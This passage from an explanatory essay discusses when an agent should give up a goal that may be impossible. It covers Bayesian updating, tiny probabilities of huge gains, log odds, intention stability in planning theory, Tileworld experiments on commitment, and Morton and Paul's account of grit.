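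If an agent searches for a way to reach a goal and finds none, that is evidence that no way exists, but it doesn't rule out methods that nobody has imagined. The evidence is stronger the more likely the agent would have been to find a way if there were one.

Suppose the chemist starts with a belief of 0.3 that some way of making her compound exists. If she would have had an 80% chance of seeing it by now, then not having seen it should lower her belief to

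0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7)

or about 0.08. In a young field, where she might have had only a 20% chance of seeing it, her belief should fall only to about 0.26.

Many statisticians and philosophers add that she should never let such a belief fall to exactly zero unless the goal is logically impossible. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Bayes' theorem multiplies the earlier belief by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so a belief of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the chemist gave the compound no chance at all, even a flask that seemed to contain it could not change her mind. Lindley advised leaving a tiny probability for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of it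 would not persuade you.

In philosophy, *regularity* is the thesis that every contingent proposition, meaning one that could be true and could be false, has a probability strictly between zero and one. Regularity cannot hold everywhere. In standard probability theory, a perfectly sharp dart has zero probability of hitting any particular point on a line, but it has to hit one of them. Probability zero is therefore not the same as impossibility, as *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* notes. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that no regular assignment exists if the domain is large enough, even if infinitely small probabilities are allowed. These results are about vast collections of possibilities, and someone thinking about a single goal can still follow regularity.

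The rule doesn't help much with the decision, however, because probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a trillion both satisfy it. It also allows geometers to assign zero probability to squaring the circle, even those who lived before Lindemann proved it impossible. Someone who has read the proof might still assign a small probability to having misunderstood it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

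Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a way to put a number on such doubts. They were writing about catastrophes, such as the feared destruction of the Earth by a particle accelerator, but their reasoning also applies to goals. An expert who calculates that something has a very low probability has really calculated its probability *if the argument is sound*. Let m be the chance that the argument is flawed, let p₀ be the chance of success if it is sound, and let p₁ be the chance of success if it is flawed. The overall chance of success is then

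(1 − m) × p₀ + m × p₁

If the argument's conclusion is that the goal is impossible, p₀ is zero and the overall chance of success is m × p₁. Suppose a colleague calculates that the chemist's compound would fall apart at once. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the calculation is flawed, and that if it is, she has a 2% chance of making the compound. Her overall chance is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If making another attempt would lower her utility by 2, it is worthwhile only if success would add more than 2,000. In the original example success was worth 100, so this chance is worth 0.1 to her and she should stop.

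Doubts about an argument matter more when the stakes are higher. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of error. They note that an extra one in a million chance deserves attention when the outcome is a billion deaths, but not when it is a house fire.

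Estimates of m can start from how often experts make mistakes. According to research that Ord and colleagues cite, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many are never discovered. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

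Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail separately. If the chemist is 99% sure that the theory behind her colleague's work is adequate, 95% sure that the model of the compound is adequate if the theory is, and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic, then the chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.999

or about 0.94, so m is about 0.06. Nearly all the doubt concerns the model, which might, for example, treat the molecule as if it were alone in a vacuum. That is where she should check first.

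The probability p₁ is harder to estimate, and people who hope for a surprise may neglect it. A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, so the compound may be impossible even if the proof of its impossibility is flawed. If the compound is possible, the chemist still has to find out how to make it. Her 2% could come from a 20% chance that the compound is possible if the proof is flawed, multiplied by a 10% chance that she succeeds in making it if it is possible.

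Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative to it is higher, so doubts about the argument behind it should make an agent more hopeful, even though errors can work in either direction. By the same reasoning, such doubts should make an agent less confident of a goal that it considers almost certain. For a goal with a chance near one half, they might raise the estimate, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

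They also respond to the worry that no argument could remove the doubt completely. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it. If the chemist learns of another argument against her compound that also has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.0025. With p₁ still at 2%, her chance of success falls to one in 20,000, and success would have to be worth more than 40,000 to justify the attempt. This holds only if the arguments are independent. If two calculations rely on the same model and one is wrong, the other probably is too.

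### Planning for what nobody has thought of

The product m × p₁ combines all unforeseen routes to success into a single number. Expected utility theory normally starts with a list of everything that might happen, but agents cannot list possibilities they have never thought of, which decision theorists call unawareness. Economists have modeled unawareness in several ways, with different implications for keeping options open.

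In 1979, David Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and pick something from it later. Someone might prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and chicken, for example, without being able to say what would make her want one or the other when the evening comes. Kreps assumed that adding options never makes a menu worse, and that if some options add nothing to a menu, they also add nothing to a larger menu that contains it. He proved that such a person acts as if she had in mind a set of future states s and valued each menu M at

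V(M) = the sum, over all s, of the highest u(x, s) for any option x in M

An agent doesn't have to be able to describe the states, since an observer can infer them from her choices. Kreps later used this idea to represent contingencies that an agent has not foreseen.

This gives the chemist a reason to stay able to resume the work, though not necessarily to keep working. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some unforeseen development that would make further work on the compound worth 500. Otherwise, further work loses her 20. If she keeps working, her expected gain is 0.01 × 500 − 0.99 × 20 = −14.8. But she could close the laboratory without dismantling it, and return only if the development occurs. This is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5 before the cost of storage, so she should stop work but pay up to 5 to keep the laboratory. If she can learn of the development only by doing the work herself, storing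 the equipment gains her nothing.

Kreps's theorem doesn't determine how much she should expect from the unforeseen. A 1% chance of gaining 500 and a 0.1% chance of gaining 5,000 add the same amount to the value of her menu, so we can't tell from her choices between menus which chance she believes she has. His first assumption also excludes people like Ulysses, who was better off without the option of steering towards the Sirens.

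In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, a principle for how beliefs should change when an agent discovers a new possibility. The agent moves some probability from the old possibilities to the new one but keeps the ratios between the old ones unchanged. Suppose the chemist has put her failures down to an unstable compound (probability 0.6), impure ingredients (0.3) or a faulty instrument (0.1). A colleague suggests that the glass of the flask may be destroying the compound, and she gives this a probability of 0.2. The other probabilities should then fall to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. In ordinary Bayesian learning, by contrast, the agent rules possibilities out and scales up the probabilities of those that remain.

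Until the colleague speaks, however, a chemist who follows this principle acts as though her list were complete, so the principle gives her no reason to keep anything in reserve. In 2017, Karni and Vierø extended the theory to agents who are aware of their unawareness. These agents assign a probability to discovering something they cannot yet imagine, and a utility to consequences they cannot describe. A chemist like this will make sacrifices to stay in a position to discover the unknown if she expects it to be good, or to avoid discovering it if she expects it to be bad. Both attitudes are consistent with the theory, so she cannot use it to choose between them.

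The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticized reverse Bayesianism because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, someone sees his partner entering his best friend's house when she had said she would be working late. He thinks they are probably having an affair rather than simply being good friends. Then somebody points out that they could be planning a surprise party for him. He may now reasonably think an affair less likely relative to friendship than he did before, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

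Steele and Stefánsson also observe, in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. People can therefore be selective about which options they keep open. If chemists have recently made several compounds described in textbooks as impossible, that is a better reason to keep a laboratory in storage than the general thought that anything can happen.

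### Surprises in other projects

Other projects can also succeed unexpectedly, and persisting can cause unforeseen harm. An agent who counts unforeseen outcomes only when they favour the present goal will therefore pursue that goal for too long.

Suppose the chemist could continue with the compound or start work on a new dye. Counting only the outcomes she can foresee, the compound would leave her 2 worse off and the dye 1 better off. But she thinks the compound has a 0.1% chance of an unforeseen success worth 5,000, and the dye a 0.4% chance of one worth 1,000. Each could also lead to an accident she has not thought of. She estimates the chance of this at 0.05% for each, with a loss of 4,000 for the compound and 2,000 for the dye.

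| Project | Foreseen value | Unforeseen success | Unforeseen harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | −2 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| Dye | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |

If she counts unforeseen success only for the compound and ignores harm, the compound is worth 3 and the dye 1. If she counts unforeseen success for both, the compound is still worth 3, but the dye is worth 5. Including harm lowers these values to 1 for the compound and 4 for the dye. She should therefore switch to the dye, even though the compound offers the greater expected gain from unforeseen success.

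Unforeseen outcomes favour her present goal only if they would be better on balance than those of her next best option. They are enough reason to continue only if this advantage is also larger than any foreseen disadvantage, which is 3 in this example. Pursuing the compound could have such an advantage if success were worth far more than anything else she might discover by chance, if the compound belonged to a little-known area with many untried routes, or if she could limit the harm by stopping at the first sign of trouble.

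But a long record of failure tends to count against the present goal, because the agent has already tried the approaches most likely to bring unforeseen success, while in a new project she has yet to try any. If she would hear about a breakthrough anyway, perhaps because other laboratories are working on the problem, she can benefit from it without continuing.

It would be suspiciously convenient if the unknown benefits and harms of the chemist's two projects cancelled out exactly, sparing her these guesses. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, makes the same objection to the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. The wager is the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is worth any earthly sacrifice, and the reply is that belief in one god might just as easily offend another. But if the chemist has no evidence about which way the balance tips, she has no reason to think that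 it tips towards the compound.

### Very small chances of very large gains

All these examples gave success a moderate value. If success is valuable enough, an agent that maximizes expected utility should pursue it at any chance above zero. Under Cromwell's rule, anything logically possible has a chance above zero, so it seems that an agent with a valuable enough goal should never give up.

The St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713, is an extreme example of this reasoning. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses she wins 2ⁿ. Her expected winnings are

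1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no upper limit. If the prizes are units of utility, she should apparently pay any price to play, although she has a three in four chance of winning 4 or less.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty does not depend on expected utility theory. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces its probability by only a tenth of a percent. The person accepts 50,000 trades, is left with less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life, and dies that night.

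Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- A *timid* theory sometimes allows an agent to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, in order to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
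- A *non-transitive* theory gives up the transitivity axiom, so it can count every trade as an improvement without counting the last ticket as better than the first.

Expected utility theory is reckless if an outcome's utility has no limit, and timid if it has one. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested a limit in 1728, when he wrote that twenty million coins would give him no more pleasure than ten million. If the utility of success cannot exceed 1,000, an attempt that reduces utility by 2 is not worthwhile when its chance of success is below one in 500.

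A limit on utility also has odd consequences. Suppose the utility of 10¹⁰ years of happy life is very close to the limit. One gamble gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The first gamble may count as better, because the extra second of misery lowers utility more than all the extra happy years raise it.

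Another of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments applies to every timid theory. It starts with a gamble that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes a successful gamble save 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the rest, which is surely better. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, the gamble offers a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and otherwise saves no one. If every change was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the original. In some case of this kind, a timid theory has to deny that the final gamble is better.

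Recklessness is no easier to accept. Under expected utility theory, the St. Petersburg game is better than any prize it could pay, so a player would always want to trade her winnings for another game. Beckstead and Thomas construct similar gambles for other reckless theories. A reckless agent will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good, because it would accept the same chance of a large enough finite payoff, and an infinite one is better. Barrett concludes that such an agent would have to keep looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite value. Its finite goals would hardly matter, whether or not it could reach them.

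### Rounding small chances down to zero

Most people ignore sufficiently small chances. In 1777, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed ignoring any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he noticed that a healthy man of fifty-six pays no attention to the chance that he will die within a day, although it is about 1 in 10,000. That people ignore such chances does not show that they are right to do so. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a similar policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever is at stake. He calls this *Nicolausian discounting*, because Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested it.

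Taken literally, a policy of ignoring small probabilities can rule out every outcome. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to some large N. If N is 1,000, each result has a probability of 1 in 1,002. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 would ignore every possible result, even though the game pays about $500 on average and she can lose at most a dollar.

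Attempts to reach a goal can have the same structure. In the simplified version of Tu Youyou's search, the first recipe had one chance in 4,000 of working. A researcher who considered each test separately and ignored chances below 1 in 1,000 would never begin, but if she considered the whole search as one attempt, she would see an even chance of success. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) mentions several drawbacks of ignoring improbable states, including this dependence on how we describe the world and indifference between a small risk and a much smaller one.

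Beckstead and Thomas offer a more careful version, which they call tail discounting. It ignores only the extreme ends of a gamble, except to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. This solves the problem in Pruss's game, where nearly all the results lie between the two ends. But if the threshold is 0.00001, an agent will give up any sure thing for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough gain, while a chance just below 0.00001 counts for almost nothing, however large the gain. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting either has similarly fanatical results or makes preferences circular, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

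Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* defends rounding on different grounds. It argues that our evidence usually cannot give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to treat their probability as zero. On this view, it matters whether we know a chance or have guessed it. We know the chance of throwing ten sixes in a row because we know how dice work. The chemist has no comparable basis for saying whether her chance of an unforeseen success is one in a million or one in a trillion. If success were worth ten billion units of value to her, the first figure would justify giving up as many as 10,000 units to pursue it and the second only 0.01, so her decision would depend almost entirely on a guess.

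An agent can accept this defence and still follow Cromwell's rule, although the two seem to conflict. The chemist can leave the possibility out of this year's decision without setting its probability to zero. If someone later finds a flaw in her colleague's calculation, she can raise the probability and reconsider. She loses something if the chance was real and success would have been worth an enormous amount. Nobody has found a policy that avoids this loss without committing her to pursuing ever smaller chances.

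### Counting progress in log odds

When a goal is nearly hopeless, even good work may barely change the chance of success. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from artificial intelligence, argued that humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI. He proposed that people working to prevent this should measure their progress by humanity's log odds of survival, in units he called "dignity". He noted that a project that doubles a minute chance seems to raise it only "from 0% to 0%".

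If p is the probability of success, the log odds are

log(p / (1 − p))

On a base-2 log-odds scale, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. The scale has no top or bottom, and as *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains, it stretches the differences among probabilities near zero and among those near one. Expected utility, by contrast, treats equal gains in probability as equally valuable wherever they occur. The table compares the two measures for a goal worth 1,000.

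| Change in the chance of success | Gain in log odds (bits) | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.100 to 0.101 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 0.500 to 0.501 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 0.500 to 0.667 | 1.00 | 167 |

Log odds rise whenever probability does, so both measures give the same answer about which of several definite improvements to a single goal is largest. The answers can differ when an improvement is uncertain. Suppose one plan is equally likely to leave the chance of success at 0.1% or 1%, while another will leave it at 0.5%. The first plan gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so it is better if all that matters is success. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the second plan, so someone who maximized expected log odds would choose the second plan even though it is less likely to succeed.

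The measures can also lead to different divisions of effort between goals. If two goals are equally valuable, raising the chance of one from 0.001 to 0.002 and raising the chance of the other from 0.5 to 0.667 both add one bit of log odds, but the second adds 167 times as much expected utility. Someone who used log odds to choose between goals would devote far too much effort to those that are very unlikely to be reached.

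Log odds are more useful as a progress measure than as a utility function. Suppose a goal begins with a chance of 0.001 and each year of work doubles the odds. After ten years the chance is about 0.51. The first year adds only 0.001 and the tenth adds 0.17, so the early years seem nearly worthless when measured by probability. In log odds, every year adds the same amount, which better reflects that all ten were necessary. But the first year is worth doing only if someone is likely enough to do the other nine. This also works only if each year of work really does raise the odds by a constant factor. Somebody working on an impossible goal could record the same gain every year without getting any closer to it.

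*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but objects that "dying with dignity" is a demotivating way to think about it. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win her the game, and playing to them means choosing the moves that would win if one of those cards came. This is good advice when losing by a little is no better than losing by a lot. Otherwise, as with the abandoned bridge, people also have to consider what they will be left with if they fail.

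Unlike a card player who knows which cards are left in the pack, someone hoping for an unforeseen success doesn't know what possibilities remain. Yudkowsky warned against choosing one specific miracle and acting as if it will happen, because a different stroke of luck is much more likely. A plan that needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a one in ten chance, will work one time in a thousand. An agent that relies on such a plan may use up the money or goodwill it would need to take advantage of anything else.

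## Why might an agent with limited time to think do better by persisting?

The chemist's stopping rule and her estimate of unforeseen success both assume that she can update her beliefs continuously, effortlessly and without error. But a real agent uses up time whenever it reconsiders whether to go on, and it may disrupt its other plans or judge badly because it has just failed. It can therefore sometimes achieve more by not reconsidering for a while.

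### What reconsidering costs

An agent with unlimited resources could work out at every instant which available action has the highest expected utility. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that a real agent takes time to calculate this. The longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions the agent started from.

Time spent deciding whether to continue is also time away from the work. In the original example, the chemist's best plan was worth 16.1 to her at the outset. If she spends a tenth of her working time deciding, her monthly rate of success falls from 0.1 to 0.09, and the best plan is worth only 13.9, about a seventh less.

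Plans also depend on one another. Once the chemist has decided to give the compound a year, she can lease a laboratory, hire an assistant and turn down a teaching post. If she reconsiders that decision, she has to reconsider the others too. According to lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it, avoids adopting conflicting intentions, and tends to try again if an attempt fails.

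Failure can also distort judgement. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, discuss a doctoral student who receives negative feedback on her work and comes to doubt that scholarship is worth pursuing. The feedback may be evidence about her abilities, but not about the value of scholarship. If she reconsiders her career soon afterwards, she may underestimate both her chance of success and what success would be worth.

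### Settling a question and keeping it settled

In Bratman's account of planning, an intention settles a question. Once the chemist decides to work on the compound, she stops reasoning about whether to do so and starts reasoning about where to find a laboratory. This works only if intentions have some *stability*, meaning that people tend not to reconsider them. According to Morton and Paul, Bratman thinks that agents who plan will generally do better if they have an unreflective habit of leaving a plan alone until they meet a significant problem with it.

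Bratman thinks that an agent with this habit should still reconsider her plan if the world differs in relevant ways from what she expected when she made it. He also recommends reconsidering occasionally when the stakes are high and she can think calmly without giving up much. The chemist might therefore ignore one failed experiment but review the project if her main ingredient triples in price, or during a quiet week at the end of the year.

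The philosopher Richard Holton extended this account to people who expect to be tempted. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a *resolution* as a pair of intentions, one to do something, such as give up smoking, and the other not to let contrary desires change one's mind about it. As Liberman explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton thinks that temptation often works by corrupting a person's judgement, not just by overpowering it. A smoker who wants a cigarette may come to believe that one more will do no harm. The second intention is supposed to protect her from this change in judgement.

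Holton argues that a person can keep a resolution not to smoke without acting against her present judgement, because she doesn't reopen the question. She still feels the desire, but since she doesn't deliberate again, she doesn't form a new judgement that smoking one cigarette would be best. This is his reply to the objection that if she did now think so, it would seem irrational to refuse the cigarette merely because she thought differently last week.

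This answer works only if her resolution takes effect before her judgement shifts. *Reconsidering Resolutions* develops a related objection, that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first. Someone who can persuade herself that one cigarette is harmless can also persuade herself that this is not the sort of desire she resolved to resist. Holton also argues that resisting temptation uses up willpower, much as physical effort tires a muscle, according to a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Morton and Paul cite a replication attempt by many laboratories whose results cast doubt on this effect.

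*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests another reply to the objection. When the smoker gives in, she disagrees with her earlier, resolute self, and this disagreement may undermine her present judgement. A doctor who learns that an equally good colleague has reached a different diagnosis should become less confident of her own, and the smoker may be in a similar position. If so, it would sometimes be irrational for her to act on what she now thinks best, a conclusion Holton did not accept.

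How much weight the earlier self deserves depends on what the person has learned since. The smoker has learned nothing new about cigarettes, so her earlier judgement was probably better. The chemist has seen fourteen months of experiments fail. Her earlier self may have been calmer but knew less, and if she always deferred to it, she would ignore the evidence that the stopping rule is meant to use.

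### Goals that an agent keeps by definition

Computer scientists who design planning programs have had to say exactly when an agent may drop a goal. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specified how committed an agent is by giving the conditions under which it can drop its goals. They defined a *persistent goal* p as one that meets three conditions:

- GOAL(later p): the agent has chosen that p will be true at some later time.
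- BEL(not p): the agent believes that p is not true yet.
- Before the agent stops having GOAL(later p), either BEL(p) or BEL(never p) holds. In other words, it first comes to believe that p is true or that p will never be true.

An agent with this kind of goal is sometimes called *fanatically* committed. It will give up the goal if it comes to believe the goal is impossible, but not because pursuing it takes too many resources or has become pointless. Cohen and Levesque therefore defined another version with a condition q, which usually states the agent's reason for having the goal. The agent may then also drop the goal if it believes q is false, written BEL(not q). For example, if the chemist wants the compound only because a hospital needs it, q is that the hospital still needs it.

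These definitions contain no probabilities. After 24 months of failure, the chemist's belief that the compound is possible has fallen to 0.08. She does not yet believe that she will never make it, so a persistent goal would keep her working, although she should have stopped at 0.2. She could get the right answer by letting q be "my belief is still above 0.2". But then she would have to keep checking her belief, which is the work that commitment was supposed to save her.

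Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compared different degrees of commitment. "BDI" stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. In their model the future branches like a tree, and an agent believes something if it is true in every world that she considers possible. Let I be the intention to bring about φ. They define three strategies:

| Commitment | The agent keeps I until | If φ comes to look impossible |
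|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | She keeps it |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ), or she no longer believes that φ can come about | She drops it |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ), or φ is no longer one of her goals | She drops it, if she has not already done so for another reason |

The last entry depends on a separate assumption that agents have only goals they believe they can achieve. An open-minded agent that stops believing it can achieve a goal must therefore lose the goal, and the intention with it.

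Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe she has carried out her intention, even if the goal is impossible. They assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, to rule out endless procrastination, and a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by coming to believe that she has carried it out. A blindly committed geometer who set out to square the circle would eventually think she had done it. Until then she would keep believing it was possible, because she can intend only what she believes to be achievable. If an agent's beliefs are always true, the same proof shows that she will actually succeed, so she could not have been blindly committed to an impossible goal.

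Rao and Georgeff match Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true. But Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps a goal until she believes that she will never achieve it, while a single-minded agent drops an intention as soon as she stops believing that she can carry it out. The chemist began with an even chance that her compound was impossible, so she did not believe that she could make it. Under Rao and Georgeff's assumptions, she could not have adopted the goal at all, so their model cannot explain how long to pursue a goal that may be impossible.

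They also mention mixed strategies. An agent might be open-minded about her ends and single-minded about her means, so she can change her goal but doesn't keep switching between ways of reaching it. The chemist would then finish any series of experiments she had begun, unless it became impossible, and decide separately whether to keep pursuing the compound.

### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

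These definitions do not show which kind of commitment works best. In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld to investigate questions like this. They hypothesized in *Introducing the Tileworld* that the best way for an agent to control its own reasoning depends largely on its environment. In Tileworld, a simulated robot on a grid scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear. A hole can vanish while the robot is on its way to it, making that goal unreachable.

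In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish each plan before they reconsider, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) repeated and extended the comparison. The agent scored just by reaching a hole. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 units of the world's time, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 units. Each trial ran for 15,000 time steps, with 25 trials for each setting. The measure of success was *effectiveness*, the agent's score divided by the highest score possible in principle.

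Schut and Wooldridge varied the world's pace relative to the agent's, which they call dynamism, from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious agent did better once dynamism passed about 28. At that pace, a hole would last about 9 to 34 of the agent's steps on a grid 20 squares across, so a bold agent that set out for a distant hole would often have found it gone.

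The bold agent's better performance in slow worlds is harder to explain. Planning took no time in this comparison, so the cautious agent cannot have lost time by planning more often. It may have wasted steps by changing direction whenever another hole appeared slightly closer.

Schut and Wooldridge tried planning times of 1, 2 and 4 steps. Planning time hurt the cautious agent most, which plans again before every move. When planning takes 4 steps, that agent spends four fifths of its time planning. An agent that plans once for a ten-step walk spends four of its fourteen steps planning, or less than a third.

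In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack replicated Kinny and Georgeff's result in a richer Tileworld, where the agent scored more if its tiles matched the shapes of the holes and had to keep itself fueled. An agent that *filters* ignores new options that conflict with its current plans unless they seem important enough to override those plans. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

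The most committed agent did at least as well as the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, and it was largest at intermediate rates. The t statistic, which compares a difference with what chance would produce, was 1.1 in the slowest world, 7.0 at a dynamism of 20 and 0.7 in the fastest world. Values below about 2 are weak evidence of any difference. Pollack explains that in slow worlds, few new options arise and the agent has time to think about them. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to think, so commitment helps more. In very fast worlds, missing opportunities also does more harm, and both agents fail at nearly everything.

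Pollack's least committed agent never beat the most committed one, but Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent beat the bold one in worlds that changed quickly. The time spent thinking probably explains much of this difference, because the cautious agent's advantage appeared when planning took no time.

Schut and Wooldridge also designed an *adaptive* agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. They borrowed an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action with a utility of its own:

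value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time it takes

The agent should deliberate when this is positive and otherwise act. Ideally, it would reconsider only when doing so would change its mind, but it has to estimate this in advance. In Tileworld, the adaptive agent kept walking as long as

distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square / number of new holes since it last deliberated

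Suppose the average distance is 10 and the agent expects that four holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The right-hand side is then 2.5. If its chosen hole is two steps away, it should keep going, but if the hole is five steps away, it should stop and look for a better one.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than the other two at every rate of change. As planning time increased, its effectiveness fell close to the bold agent's, though it took far fewer steps to achieve the same score. It also reconsidered more readily when planning took longer because, as Schut and Wooldridge explain, more can change while a slow planner is planning. But their Tileworld rule compares only distances and leaves out planning time, which may be why the adaptive agent lost its lead. The agent also knew in advance how often holes appear, and someone considering giving up a career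 or a research project rarely has such information.

### Grit as a standard of evidence

An agent in Tileworld can see whether a hole is still there, but people who pursue difficult goals often have to judge from setbacks whether they can succeed at all. Morton and Paul call the capacity to persevere in these conditions *grit*, and argue that it differs from willpower. A novelist may feel no temptation to avoid writing, but still give up because repeated rejections have convinced her that she will never be published. To persevere, she needs to stay confident enough that further effort could succeed.

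An agent who drops a goal whenever another option has a higher expected utility may never complete anything difficult if her estimates swing too far after each setback, because most long projects go through periods when success looks unlikely. An agent with accurate estimates doesn't have this problem. The value she assigns to continuing already includes the chance that things will improve, so if another option is still better, she should take it.

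Refusing to reconsider is one way to deal with these swings, but Morton and Paul think it goes too far, since quitting is often the right decision. They object similarly to the philosopher Lara Buchak's account of faith as a commitment to act on a belief without looking for further evidence. Buchak thinks such a commitment can be rational if the agent is already confident, does not expect conclusive evidence against the belief, and would do better in expectation by committing herself. Morton and Paul reply that the agent often can't foresee what she will have to give up for the project, and that a novelist who avoids all feedback on her writing won't learn how to improve it.

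Berislav Marušić argues instead that if an action is up to us and we have sincerely resolved to do it, we should believe that we will, even if most people who make such resolutions fail. Evidence of difficulty should affect how we prepare, but we should not use it to predict our own failure. This may be plausible for staying faithful to a spouse, but it is less plausible for publishing a novel, because the novelist cannot ensure that a publisher accepts her book. Morton and Paul think that most goals that require grit are like the novelist's.

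On their own account, a gritty agent examines the evidence but needs more of it than an impartial observer would before she lowers her expectation of success. They argue that evidence sometimes permits more than one reasonable conclusion, and that an agent may then choose how to respond partly on practical grounds, such as the need to keep going through bad periods.

Suppose the novelist could reasonably start with any probability between 0.5 and 0.7 that her book is good enough to publish, and that publishers reject nine in ten good books and all bad ones. After ten rejections, the reasonable range is 0.26 to 0.45, and a gritty novelist may use the higher figure. If she should give up when the probability falls below 0.2, using the higher figure lets her go on until the 22nd rejection instead of the 14th. After forty rejections, the range is 0.015 to 0.033, so she could not reasonably go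 on even with the higher figure.

Critics may call this wishful thinking, since the novelist chooses the higher figure to help her do what she wants. Morton and Paul reply that she does not treat the benefits of confidence as evidence that she will succeed. Practical considerations affect her standards for assessing evidence, but she then has to accept the conclusions those standards support. Morton and Paul accept that delusional optimists should quit, and they think the right standard depends on an agent's circumstances. Someone in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better by responding quickly to bad news, because eight more failures would do her more harm.

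The reply is reasonable when the evidence leaves room for choice, but sometimes it leaves none. If the chemist knows her starting belief and her rate of success, Bayes' theorem gives a single probability after each month of failure, and any higher figure would be wrong.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises another problem: how an agent's reasoning before she commits fits with her reasoning afterwards. While the novelist is deciding whether to write, she presumably assesses her chances as an impartial observer would, and might put them at 0.5. Once she has decided, she may use 0.7, although she has learned nothing about her talent. Morton and Paul accept that commitment can change how a person should reason. Those who find this implausible could say she should keep her beliefs as accurate as she can and use a different rule for acting on them.

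### Fixing a period or recalculating at each setback

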